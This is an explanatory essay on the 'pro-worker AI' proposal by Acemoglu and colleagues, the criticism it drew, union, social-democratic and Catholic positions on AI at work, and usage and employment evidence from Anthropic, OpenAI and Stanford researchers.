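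Taxi driving shows both effects. Ride-hailing apps let people become drivers without knowing the streets or buying an expensive permit. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated from a government survey that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from 288,971 in 2000 to 780,371 in 2018. Average earnings in the occupation fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the average for all workers, but because there were so many more drivers, their combined earnings more than doubled relative to the average worker's pay. Established drivers lost much of their advantage, while several hundred thousand people gained access to a job they presumably preferred to their alternatives. The economists acknowledge these benefits but do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker. Driverless taxis may now eliminate the jobs of both established and newer drivers.

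### Why firms might buy the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why companies might not buy pro-worker AI, though they should want it if it makes employees more productive. The simplest reason is that automation may be more profitable, or pro-worker tools may not work well enough. In either case, companies are choosing sensibly and there is no market failure to correct.

Their strongest argument concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose ten workers each earn $80,000 at a very profitable company but could earn only $60,000 in another job. A machine that does their work costs $700,000 a year.

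| Yearly effect of buying the machine | |
|---|---|
| Company saves wages of $800,000 and pays $700,000 for the machine | +$100,000 |
| Workers move to jobs that pay $20,000 less each | −$200,000 |
| Both together | −$100,000 |

The company buys the machine even though doing so leaves the company and its workers poorer overall. If the workers had cost $60,000 each, or $600,000 in total, the company would have kept them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo which found that firms do aim automation at highly paid tasks of this kind. Managers fighting a union may also buy machines to weaken it, whatever the effect on output.

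AI developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading companies already know how to build and sell software that cuts costs, and start-ups often hope to sell their products to those companies or be bought by them. Workers can also hinder pro-worker AI if they are unwilling to learn a new tool.

The economists also blame the field's attachment to artificial general intelligence. Acemoglu called that ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI" at an event MIT Sloan described. He told Axios that there had been other ideas of AI as a partner for people, but that "the AI community never got on board with them" and a "replacing humans agenda" took hold, partly because of science fiction (Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* (2026)).

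None of this establishes how large the problem is. The economists write that no authoritative estimates exist and call their view of the market an informal assessment. In the abstract of the Hamilton Project version, Acemoglu and colleagues write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

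### Nine policies

Some of the proposals would influence which tools developers make. Others would change the reasons employers have for replacing people.

| Policy | How it could help |
|---|---|
| Start with health care and education | Government pays for much of both, so it can buy tools that support nurses and teachers |
| Build AI expertise in government | Officials learn to set goals for such tools and judge them |
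| Direct research grants | Researchers study how people and AI can make better decisions together |
| Hold competitions | Developers compete for public money instead of building to a fixed specification |
| Tax hiring and software more equally | Employers no longer have a tax reason to prefer machines |
| Enforce competition law | Start-ups depend less on the dominant companies |
| Give workers a voice | Unions and other groups can seek limits on untested AI and surveillance |
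| Discourage "expertise theft" | Workers get more control over the use of their skills to train AI |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Nurses and others can use AI to take on work now reserved for doctors and other experts |

Government has the most influence where it already pays for services. It paid $2.1 trillion of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023 through public insurance, and it funds 92 per cent of spending on schools. After a 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalised those that didn't, the share using them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that government can spread a technology quickly, but not that it can choose one that makes a nurse's expertise more valuable, which is much harder to specify in a contract.

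Research grants have less influence. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, which the economists consider enough to make a difference. But Meta alone planned to spend more than forty times as much on AI chips and infrastructure in 2026. Public money could still matter for research that companies neglect, such as how to keep people from trusting an AI's wrong answers. People and AI working together sometimes make worse decisions than either would alone.

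The tax proposal does not require anyone to judge particular tools. An employer who pays a clerk $60,000 also owes $4,590 in payroll taxes, so the clerk costs $64,590. If software that does the same work costs $62,000, the employer will choose the software, even though the clerk would be cheaper without the tax. Equal tax treatment of labour and software would remove this distortion but affect only decisions that were already close.

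"Expertise theft" includes companies training AI on their own employees' work, as Meta tried to do with its tracking software. The economists write that few people would willingly train an apprentice meant to replace them. They do not specify what rights workers should have, and a company could make consent a condition of employment.

Loosening licensing rules fits Autor's hope for nurse practitioners, but how "pro-worker" it is depends on which workers one means. Doctors are also workers, and the American Medical Association has opposed such changes for decades.

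In a July 2026 essay in *The Humanist Review of AI*, Acemoglu offered a shorter list of policies: equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising to weaken the dominant platforms, and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data. He does not expect these to be enough alone. He wrote that the most important tool is "not a silver bullet policy" but a change of perspective, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026). In an April interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he and Autor also discussed wage insurance with the comedian Jon Stewart. Wage insurance would not change the direction of AI, but it would help workers harmed before that direction changed.

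### Would universal education count?

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, was "very much annoyed" by the proposal. He thinks its definition of pro-worker technology contains a paradox. Such technology is supposed to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and expanding workers' abilities makes it less scarce.

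Gans applies the definition to education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Mass schooling ended that advantage, so by the economists' reasoning it was an expertise-levelling technology with mixed effects on workers. Gans doubts that anyone, including Acemoglu and colleagues, would hesitate to call universal education pro-worker.

The value of a skill also depends on demand, so the paradox is not quite a contradiction. Far more people can write software now than in 1960, but employers' need for software grew too, and programmers remained well paid. A technology can spread a skill and also raise its value if it creates enough new uses for the skill. The economists also say that technologies outside their preferred category may still be good for society, so they could accept Gans's description of education and still support schools.

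Gans's objection is more serious when the proposal is used to decide what governments should support. If universal schooling would get only a mixed rating, the rating is a poor test for that purpose. The rating is also hard to apply in advance. The economists imagine an AI tool that tells a teacher where each pupil is struggling, and they say schools might then want to hire more teachers. Gans replies that the tool might instead allow more people to teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. Nobody can know which effect the tool will have until schools use it.

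The writer Karthik Tadepalli goes further in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (2026), arguing that a tool's effect on workers depends on the economy, not on the tool. Fertiliser, for example, did not automate any farm task, but farms needed fewer workers because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. By the same reasoning, one tool could leave the tax office with five clerks or fifteen.

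That is right about the number of jobs, but it understates how much the tool matters. Accounting software and stock scanners took over different parts of clerks' jobs, and the two groups' wages moved in opposite directions. An airline could predict fairly confidently that the Automator would reduce the need for certified mechanics, even if it could not predict how many people the airline would employ. Governments can often recognise a tool meant to make training unnecessary, but they will have much more trouble identifying one that will create new expert work.

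### Whether governments can steer

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, took up Gans's critique a few days after the proposal appeared. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs come from millions of business decisions that federal planners cannot foresee. Cash machines were expected to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Satellite navigation replaced map-reading and later made delivery apps possible. A government that designs technology around existing jobs might prevent new kinds of work from appearing.

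Tadepalli points out that the number of tellers later fell, once smartphones made mobile banking possible and customers needed fewer branches. Nobody designed the iPhone to replace tellers, so the example supports AEI's point that such effects are hard to predict, but not its optimism about how they turn out.

AEI also expects higher productivity to raise wages "eventually". British handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the first decades of the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that British wages later rose, but by then a weaver who was 30 in 1810 would have been old or dead. They attribute the rise largely to the skilled work created by railways, new industries and offices.

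Both Gans and AEI ask which market failure justifies intervention, as pollution justifies a charge on fossil fuels. The example of the machine that costs $700,000 shows one such failure, because the company ignores the loss to its workers just as a polluter ignores the damage to its neighbours. But correcting that failure means changing the incentive to replace highly paid workers, and most of the nine policies do not do that directly, which supports Gans's description of them as a "laundry list".

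Tadepalli suggests dividing the proposals into two groups. Grants, prizes and public purchasing are meant to change the technology, so officials have to decide which tools will help workers. Tax reform, competition law, workers' voice and rights over expertise change the incentives around the technology, and could work without anyone having to predict which tools will help. Tadepalli considers this second group sensible but would rather call it redistribution. "Predistribution" is more accurate, since these rules would change what markets pay in the first place. AEI also wants government to keep markets competitive and invest in training, so the dispute is partly about whether to call such policies steering.

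Government also cannot avoid influencing AI, because it already taxes wages and software at different rates, decides which medical services public insurance covers, and determines who may practise medicine. AEI's warning is a good reason to be humble about new subsidies, but not to leave an existing tax bias in place.

Objections have also come from the left. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to deliberate policies that weakened workers relative to employers, and little of it to technology. On that view, a government should start by giving workers more power rather than by shaping AI.

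The economists defended steering at the proposal's launch on 25 February, before AEI's criticism. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Johnson called the present path "regrettable" and "avoidable". Mechanize's founders, by contrast, say there is no choice of path. Acemoglu said government could not change course alone and wanted AI researchers to change their priorities. Autor hoped only to steer "modestly", to the degree possible. This limited aim is easier to defend against AEI, but it might achieve little against the largest AI companies' spending.

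Acemoglu and Gans debated the wider issue in public in October. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) quotes Acemoglu as writing that if AI is even half as important as people say, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide". Acemoglu rejected political polarisation and the difficulty of the subject as reasons to leave AI to experts. Separately, he proposed keeping AI within safe areas of use. Gans objected that this would be "basically anti-experimentation" and would leave discovery to a few. He would rather let people try AI and deal with problems as they appear. That approach works best for mistakes that people can reverse. A company can stop using a bad tool, but an occupation would take longer to recover from ten years without training beginners.

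### If AI learns the new tasks too

Amodei expects AI to do many of the new tasks as well, which is the most serious challenge to the proposal.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such AI is probably far off and that treating its arrival as certain would be foolish. A society that stopped training people because AI might soon know everything would be in serious trouble if the forecast was wrong. They also argue that AI is better suited to helping workers than to replacing them, because an automatic system has to be right nearly every time, while a doctor can benefit from a tool that is sometimes wrong, as long as the doctor notices the errors.

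The argument from errors gets weaker as AI improves. If a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job correctly about 82 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 98 per cent, which may be better than a person would do. Developers are also training AI specifically on the tasks it still fails at.

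Acemoglu expects slow progress. In the July essay he estimated that AI could fully replace people in less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years. Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within five years covers a narrower group of jobs, but the two can hardly both be right about how fast AI is advancing. Acemoglu also told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". He still takes that possibility seriously. In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, the French version of an essay in *Nature*, Acemoglu (2026) wrote that replacing human labour on that scale would have unprecedented consequences. He also joined thousands of economists and AI researchers in signing a statement that urged governments and technology leaders to act.

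Suppose again that, in the model of 100 tasks, machines take over ten of people's 60 tasks and ten new tasks appear. If people do all ten new tasks, the labour share is 55 per cent. If AI does five of them, it is 50 per cent, and if AI does all ten, it is 45 per cent. New tasks raise labour's share only if people do a larger proportion of them than they do of the old ones.

The time AI takes to learn a new task also matters. If ten new tasks appear each year and AI needs ten years to learn each one, people have about 100 such tasks at any time. If AI needs only one year, they have ten. AI might speed up invention enough to create 100 new tasks a year, restoring the total to 100, but people would have to change tasks every year. Two years of training for a new task would be wasted, because AI would learn the task before the training ended.

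People could keep doing some new tasks for longer because customers want a person or the law requires one. The economists' policies would also matter in the years before AI can do nearly everything, and there could be many of those years if Acemoglu is right. But several of the policies would stop working if AI became both capable and cheap. For example, abolishing the payroll tax would not save the job of a clerk who earns $30 an hour if AI could do the same work for 50 cents.

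Rights over expertise might last longer, because AI companies would have to pay for the knowledge even if they no longer needed the worker. One clerk's records would not be worth much, since a developer could buy another clerk's instead. The clerks would have to bargain together before the AI had finished learning from them.

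## What unions, social democrats and the Catholic Church ask of AI

Clerks who want to be paid for what AI learns from them have to bargain together, which is what unions are for. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), its British counterpart, both published programmes on AI in 2025. Neither wants to stop AI. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, calls unregulated AI the biggest threat to working people in her lifetime, but says workers are "anti-greed" rather than anti-technology, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*.

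### Notice, consent, a share or a veto

The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight principles, starting with a demand that employers negotiate with unions over new technology. The TUC's *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) asks for much the same through changes to British law. The law currently requires employers that have to recognise a union to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The TUC would add training, the organisation of work and new technology, including AI.

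The demands differ a good deal in how much power they would give a worker.

| Demand | Who makes it | What a worker would get |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice when AI will reduce jobs | AFL-CIO | Time to object, retrain or look for work |
| An assessment of each system's effects before the employer uses it | TUC | Information |
| No collection of workers' data unless they opt in | AFL-CIO | Consent |
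| Human review of automated decisions, with a right of appeal | AFL-CIO | A second decision, by a person |
| Freedom to override an AI decision | AFL-CIO | A veto over that decision, but not over the system |
| Bargaining over new technology | Both | Influence, and possibly a share of the gains |
| A third of board seats at companies with over 250 staff | TUC | Votes, but not a majority |

If the owner of the tax office had to give six months' notice, each of the five redundant clerks would earn another $30,000 and have time to look for work, but the office would still be down to five clerks in the seventh month.

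Bargaining doesn't give American unions a veto either, because employers must bargain in good faith over pay and working conditions but can generally impose their last offer if talks reach a genuine deadlock. The union can then accept it or strike. The AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7*, passed at its convention in June 2026, goes further in its wording and calls for working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. "Whether" implies a right to refuse, but the measures that follow are bargaining rights, safeguards, training and a stronger safety net. The federation also demands that workers share in the economic gains, but doesn't name a percentage.

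### What unions have won so far

Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* reports that the Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas, has won a requirement that casinos tell workers before introducing new technology.

In 2024 the union federation UNI and three employers' federations signed a broader agreement for European bank staff, a joint declaration that employees have the right not to be subject to significant decisions based only on automated data. The TUC also quotes clauses saying that banks should train staff in new technologies during working hours, limit AI surveillance of staff, and not sell their data. Unions and employers then have to turn these principles into rules in each country and company.

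Hollywood's writers won more control over AI in 2023, when the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and secured a three-year agreement. Under the agreement, a studio must tell a writer if any material it provides came from AI. The studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.

The agreement also says that text produced by AI does not count as source material. Writers earn less for rewriting a script than for writing one, so if a new script paid $100,000 and a rewrite paid $40,000, a studio could otherwise have software produce a poor first draft and pay a writer $40,000 to rewrite it.

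The AI clauses do not guarantee anyone a job. A separate clause does more for employment by requiring most television series to hire a minimum number of writers, from three for a short season to six for a long one. The guild and the studios did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that they could not.

The writers won because the studios could not make new shows without them. A strike by tax clerks would be much less effective if their employer's software could keep preparing returns. Unions therefore have good reason to negotiate over AI early, but fewer than one in ten American workers belong to a union. The AFL-CIO aims to recruit at least 2 million more members by 2032.

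### How Sanders's staff counted 97 million jobs

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to give workers votes and shares in large companies whether or not they have a union. He made the case in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by his staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labour and Pensions Committee. Its headline finding was that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, more than three-fifths of the total.

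The staff used ChatGPT to produce this figure. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model sort 15,638 tasks from the federal government's descriptions of 774 occupations into four groups: tasks that machines could not do within ten years, could do with a person involved, could do in part, or could do entirely. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as much as supplementary ones. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

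Suppose a job has two core tasks and one supplementary task, and the model rates one core task as fully automatable and the other two as impossible to automate. The automatable task has two-fifths of the weight, so the job might score 40 per cent. Treating that score as a loss of 40 per cent of the workers assumes that demand never grows when a service gets cheaper and that nobody finds new work to do.

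The ratings are also weak evidence. A language model has no special knowledge of what a kitchen robot will cost in 2035, yet its ratings imply that machines will replace 89 per cent of fast-food workers, 64 per cent of accountants and 40 per cent of nurses. Sanders's staff admit that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that the analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations. The 97 million figure is better read as a rough guess at how much work machines might be able to do than as a forecast of unemployment.

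The report is more convincing when it quotes what companies tell their investors. Kodiak, which makes self-driving lorries, listed rising drivers' wages as part of "the problem" it would solve. Its competitor Aurora advertised that driverless lorries need no ongoing driver training and no workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are hurt at work. Both companies market their technology as a way to do without drivers, whatever its eventual effect on the number of jobs.

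Sanders's remedies do not depend on the 97 million figure. They include a tax on robots, a 32-hour week at full pay (which OpenAI later suggested that employers try), and a rule that large companies give at least 20 per cent of their stock to workers. If a company worth $1 billion had 2,000 employees, each would get shares worth $100,000. At a 3 per cent dividend, those shares would pay $3,000 a year, too little to replace a wage. Employees who lost their jobs would benefit only if they could keep the shares.

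Workers would also elect at least 45 per cent of each large company's board. On a board of 20, they would elect nine directors, and the shareholders' eleven could still approve a plan to replace workers. But the workers' directors would see the plan before it took effect, and they could block it by persuading one other director, since a plan normally fails if the vote is tied.

### A say at work in Germany and Britain

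Sanders cites Germany as a model for worker directors. Workers there elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, though the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. German employees also have power closer to their daily work through works councils. Staff can elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, whether or not they belong to a union.

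Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee made up of a neutral chair and equal numbers from each side. Since 2021 the employer has also had to tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and the council can call in an expert at the employer's expense to assess it.

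If the tax office were in Germany and its form-filling tool recorded how many returns each clerk finished, the works council could block the tool until the owner agreed, for example, not to use those records to discipline anyone. The council would not have this right if the tool recorded nothing about individual clerks, even if it made half of them redundant. A Hamburg labour court ruled similarly in 2024 that an employer did not need the works council's consent to let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there.

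The council has less power over job losses. In a company with more than 20 employees, it can usually force the employer to agree to a "social plan" that compensates people for large-scale layoffs, but it cannot forbid the layoffs. The ten clerks would not get a social plan because their office is too small.

Britain's main social-democratic party, Labour, made a similar promise on surveillance before it won power in 2024. Its employment programme, *Make Work Pay*, said employers would have to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives over surveillance technology, with the aim of reaching agreement. Its election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models.

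The TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026) records Labour's progress two years later. The government had named "pro-worker AI" as a theme of its plan to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of rich democracies, and had dropped an intention to weaken copyright. But the AI bill had not appeared, and unions were still pressing for the promise on surveillance. With a large majority in Parliament, Labour cannot easily blame others if its proposals go nowhere. Its aims of helping workers and speeding up adoption may also conflict, since employers who have to negotiate over AI will often adopt it more slowly.

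### Why income is not enough

Social democrats and unions object to leaving employers free to use AI as they like, even if the government supports everyone who loses a job. One reason is that most of the harm workers report happens while they are still employed. In a British survey by the IPPR, a progressive think tank, one worker in five said AI was making their job worse, while one in 25 said they had already lost a job because of it. Payments to the unemployed would not help workers whose jobs are getting worse. Half of the workers said they had no say in decisions about AI at work.

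Workers also know things that managers don't. In 2016 Britain's Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers who represent people on low incomes, did not consult its caseworkers before introducing a system to assess barristers' fee claims. The system got 19 per cent of claims wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the caseworkers. A union representative was central to finding the problem. The case shows that consultation can prevent an expensive error, but it does not support the TUC's (2026) more general view that AI has yet to raise productivity much "largely because" employers exclude workers from decisions. Software that doesn't work well enough is at least as likely an explanation.

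The last reason is that an income would not replace workers' economic leverage. A clerk can bargain over her share of the gains only while the office still needs her. The IPPR has therefore proposed portable benefits that workers could spend on union membership, other workers' groups, legal help or training. These could help the many people whose workplace has no union.

### What workers want to hand over

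Workers with more say over AI would not simply keep it out. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. They asked how much workers would want an AI system to do each of their tasks for them completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, the workers had to think about whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

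The average answer was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks. It was 4 or more for 7 per cent of tasks and 2 or less for 6 per cent. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1 per cent of their tasks. Several were happy to have help with organising their work but not with creating it, which is close to the position Hollywood's writers won in their contract.

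When asked how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent of the workers expressed some fear or dislike. Of those, 45 per cent did not trust AI to be accurate or reliable, and 23 per cent, or only about 6 per cent of the whole sample, mentioned fear for their jobs. But workers tended to be less willing to automate tasks where they worried about job loss.

These results suggest that workers do not oppose automation in itself, but they are little evidence of support for automating whole jobs. Workers who want more time for valuable work assume they will still be employed. A tax clerk might gladly give up typing in figures if she could spend the time with customers, but feel very differently if the owner planned to dismiss her. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. On nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

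The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn and two websites where people find paid online work or surveys, so the sample was probably more comfortable with technology than the workforce as a whole. They asked only about tasks done on a computer, and AI agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. But the survey still supports the unions' demand for a role in research. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks, 41 per cent of the matches were to tasks workers did not particularly want automated.

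### The dignity of the person who works

The Catholic Church makes several of the same demands as the unions, but for different reasons. American unions see the Church as an ally. In 2026 the AFL-CIO's convention passed a resolution honouring Pope Leo XIV and linking him to Leo XIII, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891), a letter setting out Church teaching, defended workers' associations and a living wage.

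In May 2025, two days after his election, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, and that the Church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution" and to AI. A year later he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

The Catholic teaching on work that Leo XIV inherited rests on the dignity of the worker. John Paul II gave the fullest account of it in *Laborem Exercens* (1981). He argued that the value of work comes mainly from the person doing it rather than from what it produces, because through work people use their judgement, support their families and develop as human beings. Software may prepare a tax return as well as a clerk would, but nobody becomes more capable or responsible by preparing it. John Paul II called technology an ally of workers that can become almost an enemy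 when it takes away their jobs, satisfaction or responsibility.

Leo XIII wrote that a worker who accepts harsh terms out of necessity or fear of something worse is "the victim of force and injustice", so her consent does not make the wage fair. Suppose AI has pushed the going rate for a clerk's work down to 50 cents an hour, and she accepts because she has no other offer. By Leo's standard she has been wronged, while someone who thinks only about bargaining power would say she had very little and got what the market would pay.

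A union loses power as employers find substitutes for its members. The Church's argument from human dignity holds even if no employer needs their work, which makes it especially relevant to a future of full automation, when workers would have little to bargain with. But the Church has to persuade employers, voters and governments, whereas a union in a strong position can shut down an office and force concessions from an employer that disagrees with it.

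The Church also asks for more than an income, which would not by itself give people something worthwhile to do. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, says AI should assist human judgement rather than replace it, and warns against treating workers as "cogs in a machine".

One could object that dignity cannot require a job, since pensioners and people too ill to work have as much dignity as anyone else. The Church would agree that they do. John Paul II counted much more than paid employment as work, including bringing up children, so a society with few jobs could still satisfy him if people had an adequate income and real responsibilities. But he would have expected that society to make sure they had both, not leave it to whoever owned the machines.

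### Current workers, customers and job-seekers

Protecting current workers' jobs can be expensive for everyone else. The tax office prepares 25,000 returns a year at $40 each. Dismissing five of its ten clerks would save $300,000 a year in wages, enough to cut the fee by $12 if the tool cost nothing and the owner passed on the whole saving. If a union contract kept all ten clerks and they found nothing new to do, each customer would pay $12 more a year to preserve those five jobs. Many of those customers may earn less than the clerks' $60,000.

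Protecting existing staff from dismissal could also hurt job-seekers. An employer who cannot dismiss anyone has good reason not to hire, and the easiest way to keep a promise to existing staff is to stop taking on beginners. The TUC itself says that job losses from AI are concentrated in junior roles.

Workers' interests also conflict with one another. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that unions see jobs for their members in building data centres, while Sanders has called for a halt to new ones. The same federation could represent electricians who wire data centres and clerks whose work is taken over by the AI running in them.

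The TUC openly accepts some trade-off with consumers. It wants regulators to give workers' welfare the same standing as consumers', because it fears that companies will otherwise compete by cutting pay and making people work harder. Most consumers also live on wages, and lower prices are not much use to those whose employers have replaced them.

Many of the protections unions ask for also help people who aren't members. Customers benefit when staff can report that a system is getting a fifth of its decisions wrong. The AFL-CIO wants human review of automated hiring decisions, which would protect job applicants rather than members. The TUC also favours industry-wide bargaining, which would cover people hired later and by other firms. The law professor Anne Lofaso told Bloomberg Government that when unions win something in a contract, there is political pressure to extend it to other workers.

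That is a good answer for rules on notice, data and appeals, which cost customers little, but a much weaker one for rules that fix the number of jobs, like the minimum number of writers on a television series. Compensation is usually a better way to protect people than a ban on dismissals. Requiring the tax office to give each of the five clerks a year's notice or a year's pay would use up the $300,000 saving in the first year. From the second year, the owner could cut the fee by $12.

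## What AI is used for and what has happened to jobs

Unions, economists and AI companies are arguing about AI's effects on jobs, which are hard to measure. AI companies can see what people ask their systems to do, and payroll and census data show who has a job. Neither source shows AI taking over someone's work, so researchers have to infer that from changes in the data.

### Five kinds of conversation

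Anthropic publishes detailed usage figures in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. For most editions it has sampled about a million conversations with Claude and matched each to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. A Claude model then classifies how the user and the AI divided the work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines five types of interaction and sorts them into two groups.

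| Type | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | A clerk tells Claude to fill in a return and accepts the result | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Claude fills in the return, and the clerk reports errors until it goes through | Automation |
| Task iteration | A clerk and Claude work out a letter to the tax authority together | Augmentation |
| Learning | A clerk asks how a new deduction works | Augmentation |
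| Validation | A clerk asks Claude to check a return she has finished | Augmentation |

The difference between automation and augmentation is sometimes small. If someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, Anthropic counts the exchange as a feedback loop, which is a form of automation. If the user had also suggested some of the new wording, it might have counted as task iteration, which is a form of augmentation.

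On Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude, the two groups have stayed fairly close in size. A few conversations fit neither group. The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic (2026) and the last from a summary, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026).

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
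| February 2026 | 53% | 44% |

Directive conversations accounted for most of the change. They rose from 27 to 39 per cent of the total by August 2025 and fell back to 32 per cent by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude step by step. But the figures also depend on which model classifies the conversations. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August conversations with an older model, the automated share was 45 per cent instead of 49. That difference is as large as the fall between August and November, so the table is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

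Many businesses connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send Claude work without anyone typing into a chat window. Appel and colleagues classified 77 per cent of this API use as automation in August 2025.

Anthropic (2026) reports that the automated share of API use had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the decrease to a change in how workflows are classified rather than a move towards augmentation. Programmers had been moving from the website to Claude Code, an agent that reaches Claude through the API and splits each job into many small requests. These requests could look like collaboration even if no person took part in most of them. Over the same three months, two heavily automated uses, sales outreach and financial trading, at least doubled their share of API traffic. Anthropic expects that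 work moving to the API will be an early sign of change in the jobs concerned.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, which sorts messages by what the user wants. About 49 per cent were requests for information or advice, 40 per cent were requests to produce something, and the rest were neither. Among messages about work, the share of requests to produce something rose to 56 per cent. These categories do not match Anthropic's, because a clerk's request to polish her own letter counts as producing something even though she wrote most of it. More than 70 per cent of all messages had nothing to do with paid work, so most use of ChatGPT neither automates nor augments paid work.

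### Why "augmentation" may not save a job

Anthropic's labels describe conversations, and a job can disappear even if every conversation used to do it counts as augmentation. Suppose each clerk in a tax office works through her returns with Claude, questioning its suggestions and correcting its mistakes. If that doubles her output and demand stays the same, the office needs only half its clerks, just as it would if Claude had filled in the forms by itself.

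The person having the conversation may also be a customer. Anthropic (2026) reports that tax questions were eight times as common on Claude on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If someone asks how a deduction works and then files the return at home, the conversation is classed as "learning", which counts as augmentation, even though a clerk who would have prepared the return has lost a customer. Conversely, a request to translate a leaflet that nobody would have paid to translate counts as automation but takes no work away from anyone.

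The number of automated conversations can also rise sharply while their share stays about the same. If 41 per cent of 100 conversations are automated one year and 44 per cent of 1,000 the next, the number rises from 41 to 440.

Which tasks AI takes also matters. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic looked at what would remain of various jobs without the tasks it saw Claude doing. Travel agents would lose the complicated planning and keep ticket purchases and payments. Property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. The travel agents resemble the inventory clerks whose wages fell, and the property managers resemble the accounting clerks whose wages rose.

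Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their conversations in May and June 2026. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their own pay, job security and chances of finding new work. They may be right, because the person directing the tool is often not the one whose work it does. Managers made up 23 per cent of the sample. Only 10 per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but over a third put a junior colleague's chance of job loss above 60 per cent.

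### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has affected employment also concerns junior staff. It comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month.

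They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on, and divide them into five groups. They then compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. For every 1,000 of these young workers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two most exposed groups had about 890 by June 2026, and the other three had about 1,100. The most exposed groups therefore had 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others.

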